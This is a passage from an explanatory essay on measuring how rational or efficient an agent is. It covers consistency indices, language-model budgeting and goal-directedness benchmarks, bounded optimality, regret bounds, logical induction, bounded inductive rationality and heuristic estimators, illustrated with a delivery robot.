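Choi and colleagues tested for this mistake by adding a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped. The mirror image of the choice above offers 90 points in the first account or 60 in the second, and the person takes the 60. Each time, the person spent the whole budget, but what they chose the other time would have cost only 60/90 of it, so the pair has an index of 0.67. With the mirror images included, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

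The mirror test can detect this mistake because it assumes that people believe the chances are equal and don't care which account pays them. A low score might mean that a participant made a mistake, misunderstood the instructions or has an unusual preference for the first account, so the joint-hypothesis problem arises again.

The ordinary index seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. In 517 households, Choi and colleagues compared wealth with the index of whoever handled the household's finances. An index one standard deviation higher went with about 18 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Controlling for earlier years' income in a smaller group hardly changed the result. This is a correlation, and the households reported their own wealth, but the index probably measures more than how carefully people use a mouse.

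### Language models with money to spend

Language models have scored higher than people on this kind of test for several years. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgeting tasks covering risk, payments over time, sharing with others and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But every task had only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so contradictions were easier to avoid than they would be in a shop.

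Later studies have found less consistent behaviour. Andrews reports that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices substantially less consistent. A 2026 study by Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though models that reasoned for longer did much better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. It also raises the question of who the agent is in these tests, since the theory assumes a single person choosing from explicit budgets.

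*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from the numerical scores that models give to the options on a menu. Every model preferred more to less, and their rankings were mostly transitive. The study distinguishes this coherence from giving the same answer when only economically irrelevant features change. Andrews suggests testing for both by describing the same choice in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers.

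*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether models spend money well. Models answer questions on a budget and can pay for a costly deep-research tool. One set of questions required the tool, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of 115 questions when its budget was 202 units, which was too little, and on only three when its budget was 644. On 72 easier questions, where cheap evidence was enough, Google's Gemini model used the tool 1.4 per cent of the time on a tight budget and 19.4 per cent on a loose one.

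These errors have a predictable direction, so an observer who can tell hard questions from easy ones could advise GPT-5.4 to buy more research on the hard ones and Gemini to buy less on the easy ones. Both models are therefore inefficient relative to her, regardless of their consistency scores.

### The best program for the machine

A contradiction may result from a sensible shortcut. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) wanted a standard that allows such shortcuts but still gives designers a target.

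They found three existing standards unsatisfactory. Perfect rationality is impossible because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long. A metalevel-rational agent picks the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but working out what to think about also takes time and can be harder than the original problem.

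Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging the whole program instead of each decision:

best program = the l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V measures how well program l does when M runs it in E. If any program that obtained a particular gain on this machine would lose more elsewhere, missing that gain is not a failure.

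A bounded-optimal agent can therefore make predictable errors. Suppose a letter-sorting machine has only enough memory for the 100 most common address formats. It misroutes every letter in the next most common format, which makes up one letter in 1,000. A postal clerk can predict these errors and name the right tray for each letter, so the machine is inefficient relative to her. But the machine is still bounded-optimal if adding that format would mean deleting a more common one and no better program would fit in its memory. Similarly, the new delivery robot is bounded-optimal only if a check for lone houses would lengthen its other routes by more than 7.5 km per 100 rounds.

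The result depends on the environment as well as the machine, so a program that is nearly the best for one environment may be a poor choice for another. KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones barely affects its results in ordinary games, but it hurts them badly against an opponent who knows about the weakness.

Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. Because the exact standard is so hard to meet, they also defined a looser one. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as any program does on the original machine. The factor thus measures the program's shortfall in terms of extra hardware. If it is 2, doubling the machine's speed is enough to make up for the shortfall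 on those problems.

*R^3-Bench* (2026) tests something similar in current language models. A model gets six problems and one budget to share among them. The benchmark compares the number it solves with the expected number under an oracle's better division of the same budget. On a tight budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 0.34 problems in one subject, against 1.94 for the oracle. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the oracle in one subject, with 4.46 problems each, but fell 68 per cent short in another. The oracle favoured easy problems, and a model can't always tell which ones are easy before it starts, so some of the gap may be impossible for any program to close.

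### Using the abilities it has

It is rarely possible to find the best program for a large machine. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model instead with what it should achieve if it used the abilities it shows on simpler tasks. They define goal-directedness as:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the score from acting at random, and R_able is the score the model would get by fully using its abilities. A result of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

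In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one any number of times. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, so averaging several gives a more accurate estimate. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

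With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would allow it to average 17.3 cm, but it averages only 16.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.83. A model that measured badly even when measuring was its only task could build lower towers and still score 1, if they were as tall on average as its measuring errors allowed.

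In three other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model knew the blocks' heights and only had to state its answer. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third was the same, except that the model also had to measure the blocks.

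Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. None was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take any.

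Goal-directedness was different from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given set of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose which towers to build, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. The models ranked roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

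The method assumes that models try fully on the simple tasks and understand how those tasks fit together in the larger one. The researchers checked the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right plan. A harder problem is that developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once may be giving up some height to save time, much as Stigler's workers gave up output for leisure. Everitt and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

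The score is an average, so a rare error hardly affects it. On the map with the lone house, visiting the ten addresses in random order takes about 40 km. If we use that figure for every round and assume the new robot could find the western route when asked about that map alone, its score is (40 − 12.075) / (40 − 12), or 0.997. If it couldn't find the route even then, the error would be due to a missing ability and the score would be 1.

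In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found errors that were rare but predictable. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to walk through a maze to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, and about 97 per cent of its moves were optimal. But 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Some wrong moves would lead that way by chance, so the figure overstates the key's effect. In other mazes, which had two equally short paths with a key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

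Anyone who knows this can tell the model to ignore useless keys. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model, partly because behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model lacks ability or lacks interest in the goal. They found a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

### Failure rates and what they reveal about beliefs

An average can also hide the fact that an agent always fails at one particular goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a definition that prevents this. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal in a given class,

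P(it achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

The class contains all goals with up to n steps, where a step might be reaching a certain place or taking a certain action. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each of these goals at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent does.

Suppose the new delivery robot's goal each day is to finish within the shortest possible distance. On maps with a lone western house, it always fails and the best agent always succeeds, so δ is 1, the worst possible value. If it instead failed 1 per cent of the time on every map, δ would be 0.01. This definition therefore gives a high δ to an agent whose errors an observer can tie to a particular kind of task, even if those tasks are rare.

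It also allowed Richens and colleagues to prove that a capable agent must have learned how its environment works. Their procedure gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which it pursues. For example, a robot might have to choose between crossing a bridge successfully at most 60 times in 100 attempts and crossing it more than 60 times. A competent robot will usually pursue whichever is more likely. By repeating the choice with 70, 80 and so on, the observer can find where the robot switches goals and use that to estimate the chance that the bridge is open.

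They proved that the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. If the bridge is open 90 per cent of the time, n is 101 and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.06. So even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one reveals a fairly accurate picture of its world, provided that it can pursue long goals. The proof assumes an environment that the agent can observe fully and whose rules don't change. It doesn't require the agent to satisfy axioms such as transitivity.

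The agent's competence is essential because an agent can't achieve many long goals if its beliefs about the steps involved are badly wrong. Consistent choices between the two accounts, by contrast, didn't show whether a person's beliefs were true. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities.

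### Counting success in bits

All the measures so far need some account of what a better agent would have done. Yudkowsky proposed comparing the outcome with chance instead, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

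If only one possibility in 1,024 is as good as what the agent achieves, the agent has 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2^10 = 1,024. Each further bit halves the share of possibilities that are as good.

The old delivery robot could make its deliveries in 3,628,800 different orders. Only 1,172 of them, about one in 3,100, are no longer than its 19.5 km route, which gives it 11.6 bits. The best route is unique and would give it 21.8 bits. The new robot gets 21.8 bits on 99 rounds and 11.6 on the hundredth, an average of 21.7. Even the old robot did far better than chance, though the dispatcher could predict its mistake.

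These numbers are hard to compare across tasks. With twenty addresses, a unique shortest route would score 61 bits, even on a map where it is easy to find. One reader objected that the measure depends mainly on the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts the agent needed. For example, a program that tries 1,024 random orders and keeps the best will typically score about 10 bits without any method for planning routes. The observer also has to decide what counts as chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, meaning the outcomes we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the default were the routes of experienced drivers, the old robot might score less than one bit.

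Yudkowsky also suggested that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence that something was optimising. Another reader pointed out that this depends on what optimisers usually achieve. If every route planner on the market produced routes with at least 20 bits of optimisation, a 10-bit route would be evidence that no planner had chosen it.

The measure can't identify the agent's goal either. If the old robot's goal was to visit the nearest remaining address each time, its route was the only one of the 3,628,800 that achieved that goal, so the robot scored the full 21.8 bits. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty and answered that attributing a goal must shorten the description of what the agent does, even after counting the words needed to state the goal.

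## Replacing the single observer with a class of limited computations

An agent's choices are efficient relative to the dispatcher if she can't think of a strategy that she expects to do better. But it is hard to say which strategies she can think of. She might find a better route after another hour with the map, just as an amateur can spot KataGo's errors after reading about them. Theorists avoid this vagueness by replacing the observer with a class of procedures, such as a list of a thousand rules or every program that runs within a time limit. The agent is then efficient relative to the class if no procedure in it can find the agent's errors. Market efficiency relative to traders' memory is defined the same way.

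### Regret against a list of strategies

Suppose the delivery robot works for T days and its owner has a list of N fixed strategies, each of which picks a route every day. Each day's route earns a payoff between 0 and 1. The robot's average regret is how much more per day the best strategy on the list would have earned:

average regret = (1/T) × (best strategy's total payoff − agent's total payoff)

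An agent can keep its regret low with a simple method, which *MetaCURL* (2024) calls the exponentially weighted average forecaster, or Hedge. The agent gives every strategy the same weight at the start. Each day it follows a strategy picked at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 minus the payoff and η sets how fast the weights change. The agent's expected total regret is at most

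ln N / η + Tη / 8

The first term comes from not knowing at the start which strategy is best, and the second comes from overreacting to a few lucky days. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and dividing their sum by T gives the standard bound on average regret, √(ln N / 2T). With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 days, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 0.019 a day. A strategy that earns 0.1 a day less than the best one then has about 1/1,700 of the best one's weight after 1,000 days.

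The bound doesn't depend on any pattern in the payoffs. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for losses of up to L, which makes the best bound L times as large. An agent that doesn't know how long it will be working can lower η as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(ln N / T) for this case, which is about 0.026 a day in the example.

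Low regret is much weaker than efficiency. Suppose the bridge route earns 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, the ring road earns the reverse, and half the days are wet. If the list contains only "always take the bridge" and "always take the ring road", each strategy averages 0.5 a day. A robot that always takes the bridge therefore has no regret, but the dispatcher can see the weather and name a better route on every wet day.

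The owner can fix this by adding "take the bridge when it's dry and the ring road when it's wet" to the list. The robot's regret then jumps to 0.5. Lengthening the list raises the bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of N. Going from 1,000 strategies to 2,000 raises it from 0.0186 to 0.0195. But the number of possible rules grows very fast. If a rule can depend on 20 yes-or-no facts about the day, there are about a million kinds of day and 2 to the power of a million rules. The bound is then about 6 a day, which is useless when nobody can lose more than 1. It would take about a billion days to bring it back to 0.019.

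Even with a short list, the bound allows predictable errors. With an average shortfall of 0.0186 points per day, the agent can fall 186 points behind over 10,000 days, perhaps by earning nothing on 186 days that an observer could have picked out beforehand.

### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the list with every trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. It applied this to beliefs about mathematics, where ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2.

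In their model, each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price. A slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

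A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares in every way consistent with the theorems proved so far. A gambler who doubles his stake after each loss doesn't count as an exploiter, because his possible losses have no limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

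For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day risks at most $10 before then and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from inconsistencies. An agent in an earlier section gave 40 per cent to a claim A and 60 per cent to A and B together. A trader can buy a share in A for 40 cents and sell a share in "A and B" for 60 cents. It keeps the 20 cents whatever happens, since A is true whenever both claims are. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake about new pairs of claims, and a fast program can find them, the trader's profit has no limit.

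Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to build a reasoner that meets the criterion. Each day, it combines a growing number of traders into one big trader, then looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so a trader should sell. The model therefore requires orders to change smoothly with prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

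The same sentence shows why the reasoner needs more computing power than the traders. If a fast program could calculate the reasoner's prices, a trader could run that program to get today's exact price in advance, then place a fixed order to buy or sell. The smoothness rule wouldn't prevent this, and the trader could do it again with a new sentence each time the last one was settled.

A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. In the long run, it has something close to epistemic efficiency relative to every fast program. Suppose such a program selects a series of claims and can always find out whether the earlier ones were true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next. The reasoner's average error on that series then shrinks to zero. When the answers arrive more slowly, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.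 If the digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, a logical inductor will also learn to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a remote digit is a 7.

All of this applies only in the long run. We could replace the reasoner's prices on the first million days with nonsense, and it would still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. We also can't calculate how long to wait. If we had a formula for the day after which the price of any provable statement stays above 99 cents, and similar formulas for every price closer to a dollar, we could find out whether any statement was provable by waiting and checking its price. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every statement.

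Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't give useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task, or any upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

### Choices that must answer every better offer

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposed a similar standard for an agent that faces one choice after another. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

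Oesterheld and colleagues didn't want to use regret, because it depends on the rewards the agent would have got from options it rejected. In their example, an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or a gamble. The gamble gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain option, and 0 if it chooses the gamble. An agent that always takes the certain option gets 0.5 a round, the most any agent can get. But its regret is also 0.5 a round, because the gamble would have given 1 every time. If it takes the gamble every other round, its regret and its average reward both fall to 0.25. An agent could keep its expected regret low by randomizing in a way the environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require this.

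Their standard compares the agent with a class of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- It must not keep overestimating. Over many rounds, its average estimate must not stay above its average reward.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total, without limit.

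Suppose the delivery robot takes the ring road every day and correctly expects to deliver 60 per cent of its parcels by noon, a reward of 0.6. According to one hypothesis, the robot should take the bridge and would earn a reward of 0.7. The robot therefore has to try the bridge from time to time.

If the bridge gives 0.5 on average, each test adds 0.2 to the hypothesis's shortfall. The shortfall is about 2 after ten tests and 20 after a hundred, so the robot may keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it never stops testing. The tests can become very rare. If the robot tries the bridge on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes ten tests in the first 1,000 days. On each test it gets 0.1 less than it would on the ring road, an average loss of 0.001 a day.

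If the bridge gives 0.7, there is no growing shortfall, and the robot may reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. So from some day onwards, its own estimate must be at least 0.7. It can't just raise its estimate and stay on the ring road, because it would then overestimate by 0.1 every day. It has to start getting 0.7, by taking the bridge or finding something as good.

The bridge might also give 0.65, which is better than the ring road but less than the hypothesis promised. The shortfall then grows by 0.05 with each test, so the robot is allowed to reject this hypothesis forever, even though the bridge is the better route. But if the class also contains a hypothesis that recommends the bridge and promises 0.64, the robot can't reject that one forever and must eventually earn at least 0.64. In this theory, an observer who wants to correct an agent must name a better option without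 overstating its value.

To prove that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction among the hypotheses. Each one bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.7 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.2 every time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit. A failed hypothesis can therefore always bid again eventually, but less and less often.

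The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward of 1. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends, so it would never test this one or have grounds to reject it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the extra computing time can grow as slowly as we like.

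Such an agent eventually makes sensible bets on the digits of pi. Suppose it can repeatedly choose between a known sum and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1. If it can't predict such digits, it learns to take the sum when the sum is more than 0.5 and the bet when the sum is less. But the theory gives no guidance on its first bet. The theory also doesn't cover a robot that should save its battery for tomorrow, because the agent considers only the current reward. Bounded optimality, which requires the best program a given machine can run, applies before the agent has learned anything, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that designing a program that meets this standard is generally hard.

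We can apply their standard to KataGo, the Go program that keeps losing to the cyclic attack. Suppose a fixed version plays this opponent forever, with each game counting as one round and a win earning a reward of 1. If we take the chance of winning that its network reports as its estimate, KataGo overestimates in almost every game, because that number stays high until shortly before it loses. It then fails the first condition, whichever hypotheses we compare it with. If a hypothesis recommended capturing the stones inside the ring, an agent that met both conditions would eventually have to win as often as that hypothesis correctly predicted.

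### Errors that the estimator itself can't predict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe, works on a standard for assessing an estimator by its own estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at Y. ARC hopes to use such an algorithm to understand neural networks, because it thinks proving useful facts about large networks is infeasible.

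For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, a sensible guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. If an argument shows that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. If another shows that the digit for √102 is 4, the estimate returns to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

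Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, which they call the principle of unpredictable errors. In their simplest formal version, called iterated estimation, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Suppose G has only the digit for √101, and we use it to predict the estimate it will give once it also has the digit for √102. The prediction should be 90.5, its present estimate. If the prediction were 90, its present estimate should already be 90.

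A stronger version, error orthogonality, requires that no estimate G could make from the same arguments would help predict G's error. Without this requirement, G could be like the delivery robot whose forecasting errors cancel out over wet and dry days but still depend on the weather.

Christiano and colleagues found two problems with these definitions. An algorithm might satisfy them by cheating, recognising when someone is asking about its own future answer and repeating its present one. The equations are also hard to use in designing G, because even the simplest of them contain G's own code and don't determine how G should answer an ordinary question.

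They therefore tried a version with outside judges. An estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

where the average is over some range of problems and X is usually something easy to calculate. Suppose every problem has the form Y = 2a + 3b, with a and b drawn independently from a bell curve around zero. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its error is 2a, so anyone who looks at a can predict it. Adding 2a makes the estimate perfect. If an estimate is accurate with respect to every predictor in a set, no weighted sum of those predictors can improve it, as measured by its average squared error.

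Such an estimate can be very hard to find, even when each predictor is easy to calculate. The standard way to combine predictors is linear regression, which gives each one a weight. For one natural problem, Christiano and colleagues proved that any fast method that always finds the right weights could be used to quickly solve a famous class of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. They suspect that every other accurate way of combining the predictors would be slow too.

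Their other example suggests that accuracy may be the wrong aim. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The permanent of a large grid is extremely hard to calculate, but it can be estimated quickly from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. For the grid above, these three estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5. Combining them in a natural way gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, which is very close. But this formula isn't accurate in the technical sense over any natural range of grids. Linear regression is accurate in that sense, but it can give a negative estimate for a grid of positive numbers.

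Christiano and colleagues concluded that the version with outside judges probably won't work, and left open how to formalise the principle. In 2024, ARC said it had moved most of its effort to a related approach, which models the statistics of a network's internal activity.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak earlier looked for estimates that would seem reasonable to a large class of observers fixed in advance. Christiano and colleagues require only that G satisfy the particular arguments someone gives it. They hope this will allow a much wider range of possible arguments.

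### How the four standards compare

| Standard | Beliefs or choices | A single decision | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret | Choices | No guarantee beyond the average over T rounds | The usual method runs every strategy on the list |
| Logical induction | Beliefs | No guarantee | More than any trader in the class |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Choices, with estimates of their rewards | No guarantee | Slightly more than the hypotheses |
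| Unpredictable errors | Beliefs | Applies to each estimate if G judges itself, but only to averages with outside judges | G judges itself using no more arguments than it already has; combining outside judges may take far more power than running them |

Regret is the only one of the four that comes with a deadline, but this doesn't help with a single decision. With 1,000 strategies and one round, the bound is about 1.9, which is more than anyone can lose. Iterated estimation applies to a single estimate, but it tests whether G is self-consistent, so an estimator could pass and still be badly wrong. Yudkowsky's definition is more informative about individual cases, because the dispatcher can judge today's route using everything she knows today. However, her verdict depends on expectations that nobody has checked.

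All four standards take the goal as given, since the payoffs, or the true values of the quantities, are part of the problem. They make the observer precise, but they don't solve the joint-hypothesis problem.

The theorems also favour agents stronger than their judges. A six-year-old can't run through every strategy her chess teacher knows, so she will fail when judged against that class, however much she wants to win. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework also works with a weaker class of traders, which a less capable reasoner can satisfy. For the child, the class could consist of rules a six-year-old can follow, such as "take a queen that nobody is defending". This would make Cherniak's allowance for hard tasks more exact, but someone still has to decide which rules a six-year-old can follow, and the theorems don't help with that.
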